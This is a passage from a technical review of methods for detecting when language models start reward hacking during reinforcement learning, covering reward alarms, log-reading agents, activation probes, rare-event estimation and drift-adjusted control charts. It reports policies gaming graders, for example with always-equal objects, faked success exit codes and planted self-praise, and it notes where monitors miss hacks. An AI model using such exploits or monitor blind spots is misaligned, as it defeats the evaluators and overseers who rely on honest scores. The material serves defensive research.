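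The study also proposes the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no second judge. It uses the probabilities the policy assigns to text, and it followed the reference judges' assessment closely enough to detect when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving. Improvement can stop for other reasons, so this measure is better suited to prompting a closer check than to confirming a hack.

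### Alarms based on the reward alone

Some tools try to infer hacking from the pattern of rewards, without labels. *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for the small open-source program rlwatch, describes two such alarms. One raises a warning when reward variance exceeds three times its baseline, and a critical alert at six times. The other applies Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, to up to 200 recent rewards. The reasoning is that if some rollouts exploit a flaw and others don't, their rewards will spread out or form two groups.

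This reasoning fails for a pass-or-fail reward. With a pass rate of $p$, the variance $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, so it can triple only if the baseline pass rate is below about 9% or above 91%. A policy that honestly improved from 5% to just over 17% would trigger the warning, while one that went from 40% honest passes to 90% hacked passes would not. Pass-or-fail rewards also form two groups by definition. The higher variance threshold that the documentation recommends for these rewards would not help.

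The alarms are more likely to work with graded scores, but their default settings are uncalibrated. The program ignores the first 50 steps and calculates its baseline variance from the next 20. Five of the six planted words discussed earlier had reached a share of 50% by step 45, so the baseline in those runs would already have included the hack. The dip test uses a 5% significance level, so it can give a false warning as often as once every 20 steps if the rewards have no real second peak. The documentation gives no accuracy figures for either alarm.

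### Stress-testing the scorer

A perturbation test alters a response in a way that should not affect its quality, then scores it again. If the score falls sharply, part of the original reward came from something irrelevant to quality. In a CHERRL run with planted self-praise, for example, removing the praise from an answer should remove the 0.5 bonus and leave the clean score almost unchanged. The average fall across a batch would then equal the reward gap that Wang and colleagues use to define onset, so an engineer could estimate that gap without a clean judge. For programs, the engineer can change the inputs in the displayed tests, and a program that merely lists the expected answers would then fail.

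The method is difficult in practice because someone must guess which features might matter and alter them without damaging the answer. For example, removing the closing sentence from a medical answer could remove a warning to see a doctor. Akter and colleagues, who use this method in their Evaluator Stress Tests, therefore audit the altered responses to confirm that their meaning is unchanged.

On 2,156 expert-labeled episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments, the reported precision (the share of flagged items that were hacks) was 78.4%, and recall (the share of hacks that were flagged) was 81.7%. On 1,200 human-labeled outputs from language models, the reported precision was 74.2% and recall was 78.6%.

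The first pair of figures is weak evidence for perturbation tests in particular. In an earlier paper, the same three researchers, Shihab and colleagues, report identical precision and recall on the same number of expert-labeled episodes, but attribute them to six other detectors. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its normal value. Another triggers when the correlation between the two rewards over 50 time steps falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Both require the true reward, so they would work in few real runs. The other four check for anomalous reward statistics, unusual sequences of actions, scores outside the normal range and interference with the code that computes the reward.

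Shihab and colleagues also chose their thresholds by cross-validation on the expert-labeled episodes, so performance may be somewhat worse in new environments. They labeled another 13,091 episodes by agreement among the detectors, but left these out of the accuracy figures because including them would have meant testing the detectors against their own labels.

Precision and recall do not determine how quickly a change-point detector would respond, because precision depends on how common hacks are in the test set. If a fifth of the expert-labeled episodes were hacks, the reported figures would imply that the detectors flag about 5.6% of honest episodes, slightly worse than the last row of the table. At that false-positive rate, if only 0.5% of episodes were hacks, about 7% of flags would be correct, compared with 78% in the test. If half of the test episodes were hacks, the implied false-positive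 rate would be 22%.

### Language models that read the rollouts

A language model can also read the responses and look for suspicious patterns. The CHERRL experiments provide the best comparison so far of ways to set this up. Wang and colleagues tested their log-reading agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, on the six runs in which hacking took hold. The agent received the training step, prompt, response, proxy reward and scoring criteria for each rollout, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It could read any step, compute statistics, run its own Python code and keep a record of its hypotheses.

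Wang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. The first was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which received the same files and could also write scripts, but had no specialised tools. They ran Claude Code with four different underlying models. The second was a simpler monitor that judged each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three responses from that step and the model's written reasoning for each. One version also received the proxy reward.

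The next table gives each method's total error over the six runs. The first error column measures the distance from the reference onset, and the second counts only the distance outside the onset interval. The last two rows cover only three runs, because the step-by-step monitors raised no alarm in the other three.

| Method | Total error (steps) | Total error outside the interval | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
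| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor with reward | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The specialised agent has the smallest totals, but with only six runs, a single bad result can determine the ranking. Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus used the same underlying model as the specialised agent, so comparing the two isolates the value of the specialised tools. The VerInstruct run with planted words accounts for 104 of Claude Code's 198 steps of total error. On the other five runs, Claude Code's total was 94 steps, slightly better than the agent's 104. The agent still did better when judged by the interval, with 11 steps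 against 21 on those runs. Similarly, one run accounts for 302 of Haiku's 420 steps and another for 180 of Opus's 274.

Both step-by-step monitors missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, and adding the reward didn't help. Their results also varied greatly when Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four of the runs. The typical spread in the predicted onset was around 160 steps for the basic version, compared with about eight for the log-reading agent.

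Their narrow sampling may explain part of this. If 20% of answers contain a shortcut, three randomly chosen answers will all lack it about half the time. Even when an example does appear, a friendly closing phrase or a tidy layout doesn't look suspicious by itself. It becomes suspicious because it was uncommon early in the run and is nearly universal later. The log-reading agent used this contrast, and in its successful searches it also measured how often the suspected shortcut appeared at different steps.

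The agent reads the whole log, so it locates onset only in retrospect, and the late steps can also mislead it. An exploratory version that used a different model compared only the beginning and end of a run. It identified the hack correctly but dated the onset to the final checkpoint, step 631, when the reference onset was step 116. The main agent made similar errors on several runs when it was allowed very few tool calls.

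The appendices show the rewards for the two runs where hacking never took hold, in which the proxy and clean scores stayed close together, but they report no detector results for either. The agent can finish without raising an alarm, so running it on those two logs would have been a natural test for false alarms, although two runs are too few to estimate a rate.

An engineer could turn the agent into an online detector by running it repeatedly on the log so far. Repeated searches would be affordable, since Wang and colleagues report a cost of about five cents per search with Qwen3.5-plus, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. But they might produce too many false alarms. If each search of a healthy run had an independent 2% chance of reporting a shortcut that wasn't there, 40 searches would have a 55% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Hacking would also be harder to detect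 just after onset, when the contrast between early and late responses is smallest.

### Measuring internal activations

A language model represents text as numerical activations in its layers, and these may differ between hacked and honest responses. Miao and colleagues were among the first to use such differences as an indicator of reward hacking, in a method called InfoRM. The original 2024 version trained the reward model with an information bottleneck, a narrow internal representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards other detail. When the policy over-exploited the reward model, its responses appeared as outliers in that representation.

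The Cluster Separation Index measures how far a policy's responses have moved from those it gave before reinforcement learning. It groups the current responses into clusters, finds the distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest earlier response, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. A sharp rise suggests hacking. The 2025 version described earlier replaced the index with a probability for each response, which is easier to use with a fixed cut-off. Neither version requires examples of hacks, but both measure unfamiliarity, so they could also flag a policy that has learned a legitimate new style of answer.

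Later researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on labeled examples. Many of these probes were trained on activations from a model that already exhibited the behaviour, so engineers who wanted to detect the onset of hacking this way would have to find the hacks before they could build the monitor.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested whether a monitor built before training could work afterwards. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained for 360 steps on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model almost never hacked before this training and often did after it. The exploits included returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer and ending the test process with a code that signals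 success.

To get examples for the monitor without waiting for real hacks, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had a separate language model write reasoning and solutions of three kinds. In some, the model used an exploit. In others, it considered one but solved the problem honestly, and in the rest it never mentioned one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fed all this text through the original model and recorded its activations at one layer.

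Their monitor consists of an encoder, which compresses the activations for all tokens (words or pieces of words) so far into a short list of numbers, and a second network, which predicts the next list from the current one. They trained the two parts together, with the first number in the list also serving as a hacking score. They then froze the monitor and applied it to the trained model, which had different weights and wrote its own responses.

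The monitor's token-level AUROC was 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking token scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking token 99.5% of the time. The test left out tokens from passages where the model only considered an exploit, which are probably the hardest to classify. To judge whole responses, the researchers flagged any response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7. This rule caught every hacked response and produced 14 false positives among 553 responses.

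Some of those 14 may not be mistakes. The labels came from rules that checked only the final answer, but a language-model judge found exploit-related reasoning in ten of the 14. One response had committed to an exploit but ended before producing any code. Such a response is arguably worth flagging in onset detection, even though it would have earned no reward.

The false-positive rate depends on how many of the 553 responses were honest. In a separate test on 64 problems, 37.5% of the trained model's responses were hacks. If that share held here, about 346 responses were honest and the monitor flagged 4% of them. In the running example, a monitor that caught every hack and flagged 4% of honest rollouts would have a first-order delay of about 12 steps. If only the four flagged responses without exploit-related reasoning count as false positives, the rate falls to 1.2% and the delay to about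 five steps. A monitor with an AUROC close to 1 can therefore still be fairly slow to raise an alarm when hacks are rare.

These delays are extrapolations, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested responses from the end of training, when hacking was common, rather than from the steps where it emerged. Early exploits might be clumsier or come with more hesitant reasoning. The synthetic examples also covered the same types of exploit that the trained model later used, so the results don't show that the monitor would detect a loophole nobody had thought of. Detecting anticipated exploits is still useful, because engineers often know where a grader is weak.

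A related analysis used a version of the encoder trained without hacking labels. In hacked responses, the activations on average moved towards patterns associated with hacking before the first token that the judge marked as part of a hack. This early movement within a response might help a monitor interrupt it, but it doesn't mean that the signal appears earlier in training.

The frozen monitor remained useful after this training run partly because the run did not reward the policy for evading it. Rewarding a model for not triggering a monitor can make the monitor unreliable, so a detector of the onset of hacking is more trustworthy if the reward does not depend on it.

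## Signals that move before hacking is visible

A monitor that looks for hacks cannot raise an alarm until some have occurred. An earlier alarm requires a measurement that changes while hacks are still absent or too rare to count. Reward variance doesn't help, because it peaks only at take-off. Researchers have also tried the policy's answers to questions about known exploits, and estimates of how probable a hack is when almost none have occurred.

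### Forecasts and detections

A detector's alarm indicates that the data have already changed, while a forecast predicts a future event, such as the hack rate passing 25% within 40 steps. In the standard theory, any alarm before the change point is false, so if the change point is defined as the onset of hacking, even a perfect early warning counts as a false alarm.

Engineers can avoid this problem by defining a separate change point for the early signal. The alarm then detects a change in the signal, and a forecast uses that change to predict later hacking. Either step can fail, because the signal may only appear to change, or it may change in a run where hacking never becomes common.

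Suppose 20% of runs are heading for widespread hacking, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those and 15% of the others. In 100 runs it would sound 30 times, and 12 of those alarms would interrupt a run that was not heading for widespread hacking. An experimenter can estimate the 15% only from runs in which hacking stays rare. Some forecasts, such as those Deng and colleagues make before training starts, involve no detection.

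### Questions about finished solutions

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a policy learns about its scorer before it hacks often. They used the run described earlier, in which a 14-billion-parameter coding model learned to exploit an incomplete set of tests.

At each checkpoint, the researchers also gave the model a fixed collection of programming tasks with finished solutions, and asked three questions about each solution:

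- Does it correctly solve the task?
- Would a limited evaluator accept it?
- Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass such an evaluator and still fail the task?

The model received no test results. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. When grades of 4 and 5 counted as high, the two graders agreed on 94% of the audited answers, and their averaged label matched human raters on 92%. Because the tasks and solutions never change, a change in the grades reflects a change in the model's answers.

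The score for judging correctness crossed 0.25 at about step 27, followed by the score for predicting the evaluator at about step 47 and the score for explaining the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, by the researchers' 25% rule, began at about step 164.

Beigi and colleagues then combined the scores into one number, the share of known hacks in the collection for which all three answers scored at least 4. This number passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

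They also sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by their combined score and current hack rate. The table gives the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that showed little hacking but had high combined scores later reached a hack rate of 37%, compared with 25% for checkpoints that were already hacking at 15–30% but had low scores. The combined score therefore helps predict later hacking in ways the current hack rate does not.

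Some of that information may be how long training has lasted, since later checkpoints tend to have higher scores and are also closer to take-off. The table holds the current hack rate fixed but not the step number. A stronger test would compare several runs at the same step and check whether those with higher scores begin hacking sooner. Repeated runs of one recipe can take off at quite different steps, so there would be differences to predict.

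The first score is also hard to interpret because the grading instructions give high marks for a clear verdict with specific reasons, whether or not the verdict is right. At step 40, after the correctness score had crossed its threshold, the model's reasoning still described most of the fixed exploits as correct solutions. The early rise may therefore reflect more definite answers rather than better judgement, and ordinary practice at programming could produce the same rise in a run without hacking.

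Hacks also occur before this sequence begins. In one example that the paper follows through training, the model already fools the tests at step 40 with an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, about 60 steps before the exploit score crosses its threshold. The model's ability to explain an exploit when asked may therefore result partly from having earned reward with it. On this evidence, the combined score gives warning before hacking becomes common, but not before it begins.

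A good detector based on hacks alone might also raise an alarm well before the hack rate reaches 25%. The rate rose from 25% at step 164 to about 40% at step 180. If the whole rise had followed a logistic curve through those two points, the rate would have been between 5% and 6% at step 124, and a CUSUM with accurate labels and 256 rollouts per step would have raised an alarm before then. The true rate at step 124 may have been lower, since Beigi and colleagues describe the hack rate as rising over the final sixty steps. The combined score also has the advantage of needing accurate labels only for a fixed set of solutions, while the CUSUM needs them for every batch. A fair comparison would test both alarms on the same training runs at the same false-alarm rate.

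Reading the model's reasoning during training would have given less warning than asking it questions, because about a third of the exploit explanations that the questions brought out were missing from that reasoning. Internal activations moved slightly earlier than the answers, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. However, the researchers built these measures from the model at step 200 and applied them to earlier steps, so an engineer watching the run at step 96 would not have had them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared their monitor before training, which suggests that this problem can be overcome, but they tested it only on a model that already hacked often.

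### Estimating a probability too small to count

If one response in ten million is a hack, drawing a few thousand responses will almost never produce one. Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects the count. In a 2026 study, EleutherAI started a model's reasoning with a few words from another source, let the model finish the response, and checked whether the result was a hack. For one problem, the estimated probability of a hack is

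$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses, and $E_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is a hack and 0 otherwise. The model would write the opening $y_i$ itself with probability $p(y_i)$, and the other source would write it with probability $q(y_i)$.

Suppose one opening leads to a hack one time in ten. The other source produces this opening in one response in ten, but the model produces it in only one in a million. Of 10,000 responses sampled from the other source, about 100 would be hacks, and each would count as 0.00001 of a hack. The estimate of the model's hack rate is then one in ten million, which is correct if no other opening leads to a hack.

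To get suitable openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on coding questions followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the donor could reason again, it produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed an intention to fool the checker. Five-word openings from the donor led the original model to hack 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

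The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to teach GPT-OSS-20B 14 types of exploit, and the researchers then tested the model on ten other types. Hacking had spread very slowly in EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement-learning runs, and fine-tuning gave a more predictable learning curve. Because the model learned by imitating exploits, the results may not carry over to a policy that discovers them through reward.

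The next table compares the estimates with hack rates the researchers measured by sampling many ordinary responses. The last column is calculated from the other two. For checkpoints 6 and 25, EleutherAI's own ratios are a tenth of what these figures imply, so one set must contain an error.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | about 100,000 times too low |
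| 6 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ | 60 times too low |
| 15 | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-3}$ | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-2}$ | 35 times too low |
| 44 | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $6.6\times10^{-2}$ | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. They were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose by half. The estimate at checkpoint 76 was 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. A few heavily weighted responses can dominate the sum, so the result depends greatly on which responses the researchers draw.

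Errors this large make the estimate unusable as a safety certificate. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each produces about 100,000 rollouts. If the hack probability stayed at one in ten million per rollout, the chance of any hack during the run would be about 1%. If that estimate were 100,000 times too low, the run would contain about 1,000 hacks.

The early estimates were too low largely because the donor's openings expressed an intention to cheat, and most early hacks did not. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The share of hacks with no such word was three of four at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. The early hacks looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that fooled the checker. A monitor that searches reasoning for signs of intent would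 miss most of these early hacks.

Newer estimators may reduce the error. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, and penalise changes that would make the correction unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from a small model were on average within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true value.

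In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample all their text from the original model. They pause partly written responses, copy those that seem more likely to lead to the rare event, and weight the responses to correct for the copying. The estimate is unbiased however they choose which responses to copy, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that hacks begin with an intention to cheat. A poor choice makes the estimate noisy, though. Neither study estimated the probability of reward hacks during a training run, where engineers would have to repeat the procedure as the policy changed.

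### Predicting which exploits will spread

EleutherAI got a more encouraging result from the trend in the estimates. The researchers used only the slope of each exploit type's early estimates to predict whether its hack rate would exceed 10% at any point in training. The AUROC was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three. When the openings were written by Claude, three checkpoints gave an AUROC of only 0.52.

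The perfect score comes from six positive and ten negative cases. All six positives and two of the negatives came from the model trained on exploits, while the other eight negatives came from models trained on other data. EleutherAI acknowledges that distinguishing those models is much easier than predicting what will happen within one training run. Within the exploit-trained model, random slopes would perfectly separate the six positives from the two negatives one time in 28.

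The comparison also left out the simple alternative of counting early hacks. The measured hack rate rose tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6, so counting might have identified the exploit-trained model just as well. Importance sampling would be most valuable for exploits that have not yet appeared. Four exploit types produced no ordinary hacks before checkpoint 25. Their estimated rate was already about 0.007% at checkpoint 6 but fell to about 0.00001% at checkpoint 15, so an engineer following the trend would have seen contradictory signals.

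### From an early signal to an alarm

Neither study provides an alarm threshold that engineers could adopt. Beigi and colleagues call their threshold of 0.35 descriptive, and report that nearby values give the same order of events. But the length of the warning depends heavily on the threshold. Sustained hacking began within about 20 steps of a score of 0.55, and more than 60 steps after a score of 0.15. A score of about 0.15 is also their baseline for honest behaviour, so an alarm set that low would give the longest warning but would also go off in healthy runs.

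A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a hack rate of 48% and a combined score of 0.82, the highest score of the models compared. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the same hack rate with a score of 0.62. EleutherAI's AUC does not depend on a score threshold, because it measures only whether the cases are in the right order. The researchers set the 10% cut-off for a positive case arbitrarily and tried no others, so they did not tune it to the results.

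In a related study, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did fix their threshold in advance, and almost no warning time remained. They studied models that begin to behave badly on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. They tracked the models' activations along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, defined before fine-tuning. When calibrated on some datasets and tested on others, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

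Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. The median lead was zero. These runs involved misalignment from fine-tuning, which is a different process from reward hacking, but the result is a reason to expect shorter warnings once researchers set thresholds in advance. By contrast, the earlier *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that one internal feature sometimes predicted misalignment before sampled answers showed it, and proposed an early-warning system.

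Neither Beigi and colleagues nor EleutherAI measured an average run length. Nghiem and colleagues came closer, since their monitor raised no alarm in the 12 test runs that stayed safe. Even if those runs were independent, this result is compatible with false alarms in up to about 22% of safe runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 safe runs without an alarm.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that published monitors of internal drift also lack a null test, an easy check that compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much of an apparent change is noise. Kaplan's experiments show how hard it can be to decide whether an alarm was false. As the share of harmful advice in a model's fine-tuning data increased, its internal readings moved steadily, but its answers barely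 changed until the share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the change appeared in its answers too.

During the training of OpenAI's o3 model, an early signal rose without widespread hacking. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI found that o3 reasoned increasingly about scoring and oversight during one stretch of reinforcement learning. On alignment tests, the share of responses remarking that the task looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The observed rate of successful reward hacking across the training environments stayed very low, so a detector based on this reasoning could have raised a false alarm. Beigi and colleagues' score has a similar weakness, because it stayed high after they switched a hacking run to the true reward and hacking almost stopped.

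Both main studies also depend on known exploits. The combined score uses solutions that the researchers had already identified as hacks, and EleutherAI trained its donor on the same types of exploit that it wanted to predict. The activation measures in Beigi and colleagues' study worked fairly well on types of exploit that the researchers left out when building the measures, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.86, so they may generalise to related tricks. *Breaking Bad* (2026) avoids examples of hacking by using an internal state that strengthens as a model keeps failing at a task. That state precedes the hack within a single rollout, which is different from predicting that hacks will become common later in training.

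The remaining objection is that many quantities rise during training, so any two are likely to correlate, and one will cross its threshold first. Beigi and colleagues partly answer this by removing the activation directions for all three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing random directions had less effect. This is good evidence that the directions contribute to hacking in a trained model, but not that a rise in the score at step 124 leads to hacking at step 164. No independent replication of the forecasting result appears to have been published by early December 2026.

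Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) address the shared trend more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned one copy of an o3 checkpoint on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents stating that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. At an early checkpoint, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the model had become much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader.

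In separate coding tests, the effect of documents about the grader's preferences also grew during training, while the effect of documents contrasting user and developer preferences stayed roughly constant. A general rise in the influence of such documents would have affected both. Tests for a precursor to reward hacking could include the same kind of control, such as asking the policy equally difficult questions about its code that have nothing to do with exploits. Each measurement needs two fine-tuned copies of the model, so the method suits occasional checks better than monitoring at every step.

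Until researchers have measured false-alarm rates on healthy runs, it is safer to respond to an early signal by inspecting the run more closely than by stopping it. For example, engineers could draw 4,000 extra rollouts from the current policy and check them strictly. At a hack rate of 0.1%, that sample would contain about four hacks, while an ordinary batch of 256 would usually contain none.

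## Telling drift in the policy from hacking

The detectors described so far assume that the baseline stays stable until the change. Xie and colleagues discuss shifting behaviour mainly as something that follows a change, such as a power grid settling after it loses a line. Reinforcement learning violates the assumption from the first update because it is meant to change the policy. A false-alarm rate calculated for a stable process is therefore of little use until engineers can distinguish hacking from the other changes that occur during a run.

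### Four causes of movement

A monitored quantity can move because the policy is learning, the prompts have changed, the monitor has become more or less accurate, or hacking is spreading. These causes can move it in similar ways, as some invented figures show.

Ordinary learning can look like hacking. Suppose engineers track the share of all programs that pass the grader's tests but fail a stricter set. Early in training, 20% of programs pass the grader and a fifth of those fail the stricter tests, so the tracked share is 4%. Later, 60% pass the grader and a tenth of those fail the stricter tests, so the tracked share is 6%. It has risen by half, even though the policy now writes better programs and has never cheated.

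A change of prompts can look like a change in the policy. If the policy hacks on 4% of hard exercises and 0.2% of easy ones, the expected hack rate is 0.58% in a batch with 10% hard exercises and 2.48% in a batch with 60%. The rise deserves attention because these are real hacks, and training now reinforces four times as many per step. But the policy is no more likely to hack on a given exercise than before, and the rate will fall when the easy exercises return. Runs that present easy prompts first will routinely show this rise.

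The monitor's errors can look like hacks. A policy may learn to write small tests to check its work, which is good practice. If the monitor flags 10% of honest programs that contain such tests as tampering, and 1% of other honest programs, its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5.5% once half the programs contain tests.

The policy can look stable while hacking increases. If the hack rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the hacks become subtler and the monitor's catch rate halves from 80% to 40%, correctly flagged hacks stay at 1.6% of rollouts. A jump in the pass rate can also look like the result of an easy batch when the policy has in fact found a way around the tests.

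### Adjusting for the prompts

Hospitals face the prompt problem when they monitor surgeons, because a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will lose more of them. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a CUSUM that takes each patient's risk into account. If $p$ is the expected probability of death and $y$ is 1 for a death and 0 for survival, the patient's score is

$$m = y\ln R - \ln(1 - p + Rp).$$

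The score compares two hypotheses, that the odds of death are as expected and that they are $R$ times as high. With the common choice of $R = 2$, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68, while the death of one with a 50% risk adds 0.29.

In a training run, $y$ would mark a hack and $p$ would be the starting policy's hack rate on that type of prompt. In the example above, a hack adds about as much to the CUSUM on a hard exercise (0.65) as on an easy one (0.69). The adjustment works mainly through the honest rollouts, each of which subtracts 0.039 on a hard exercise and 0.002 on an easy one. After the switch to 60% hard exercises, the adjusted CUSUM still drifts downwards by an average of 1.8 per batch of 256. A CUSUM that used $p$ = 0.58% for every exercise would climb by about 2.9 per batch and soon raise a false alarm.

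Some hospitals instead plot the running total of expected minus observed deaths. Steiner and Woodall object that a surgeon's earlier good results can offset later deaths on such a chart, so a run of deaths takes a long time to show. They cite a simulation with 10% mortality and six consecutive deaths just before the hundredth patient. At that patient, the risk-adjusted CUSUM was over its limit in every trial, while the running total was over its limit in 32% of trials. The CUSUM avoids this problem because good results cannot push its total below zero.

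Even with risk adjustment, the false-alarm rate still depends on the mix of cases. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) set a chart to an average run length of 7,500 patients, then changed the patient mix while the risk model stayed correct. With the actual patients of six surgeons, the average run length ranged from 6,063 to 10,759. An artificial mix of much sicker patients reduced it to 4,342. Harder cases brought more false alarms, so a training run that moves towards harder prompts would need a new threshold as well as new expected rates.

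The risk model can also be wrong for the setting where it is used. *Process monitoring in intensive care* reports that one British model predicted too few deaths nationally, with 111 actual deaths for every 100 predicted, but too many in the study's own hospital, with 78 for every 100. Deaths at that hospital could have risen by a quarter and still been below the predicted number. Hack rates are harder to predict than deaths because hacks are rare at first. With 64 sample responses, a prompt whose true hack rate is 0.5% will show no hacks about 73% of the time, so engineers would have to estimate $p$ for whole groups of prompts.

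A fixed test set removes the need for a risk model. Engineers choose a set of prompts before training, sample fresh responses to them at every checkpoint, and chart the hack rate on that set alone. The same correction is available without extra sampling if the training prompts fall into known groups:

$$h_t^{\text{fixed}} = \sum_j w_j\,h_{t,j},$$

where $h_{t,j}$ is the hack rate in group $j$ at step $t$ and the weights $w_j$ never change. With equal weights for easy and hard exercises, the example gives 2.1% both before and after the switch. If the policy really began to hack twice as often, it would give 4.2%.

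A separate test set always includes every group, but it will not reveal a hack that works only on some unusual kind of exercise if the set contains none of that kind. The other causes of drift also remain, since the policy still learns and the monitor still reads responses unlike those engineers first tested it on.

### Subtracting the expected trend

Factories have long had to monitor processes that are supposed to drift. A cutting tool wears down, so the diameter of the parts it makes changes by the hour even when nothing is wrong. SAS's *Displaying Trends in Process Data* gives the usual remedy, which is to fit a trend and chart the residuals:

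$$e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t, \qquad \hat{x}_t = a + bt.$$

In SAS's worked example, the diameters have a clear trend, but the residuals show that the process is in control. For titanium milling, Harris et al. (2016) fit a more flexible time-series model during a set-up phase and then chart its prediction errors.

The residuals are only as accurate as the assumed trend. *An Evaluation of Methods for Real-Time Anomaly Detection using Force Measurements* (2018) assumed that tool wear grew linearly, but later judged this inappropriate because wear can follow an S-shape. It grows fast at first, then nearly linearly, then faster again near the end of the tool's life. Ordinary learning curves also bend, and the bend is hard to forecast from early steps.

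Even if the baseline does drift in a straight line, it would be hard to extrapolate. Suppose a monitor flags about 5% of honest rollouts, and engineers fit a line to the flagged share over the first 50 steps of 256 rollouts each. By step 150, the standard error of the predicted baseline is about 1.7 percentage points, which exceeds both the random variation of a single batch (1.4 points) and the rise that a jump in hacking from 0.5% to 2% would cause. The prediction error is also more harmful than random variation because it has the same sign step after step, so a CUSUM accumulates it. *Data-driven online monitoring of wind turbines* (2017), which charts residuals from regression models, notes that the theory of such charts has received relatively little attention and lists the effect of estimated parameters among the important issues.

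Self-starting charts take care of one part of this problem, the uncertainty in the baseline. They compare each observation with the mean $\bar{x}_{n-1}$ and standard deviation $s_{n-1}$ of all the earlier ones:

$$T_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{x_n - \bar{x}_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}}.$$

$T_n$ has a known distribution when the data are stable and normally distributed, so the chart converts it to a standard normal value and passes that value to a CUSUM. According to *CUSUM ARL* (2019), these values are independent, so thresholds designed for a known baseline give exactly the intended average run length. A chart that treats estimates of the baseline as the true values needs many hundreds of readings to get close to that length. The run length is exact only if the observer collects new warm-up data after every restart.

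A self-starting chart assumes that the baseline is unknown but constant. On a steady ramp much larger than the noise, the newest observation lies about 1.7 of the chart's own standard deviations above the running mean, whatever the slope. A CUSUM will soon raise an alarm, whether the ramp comes from hacking or ordinary progress.

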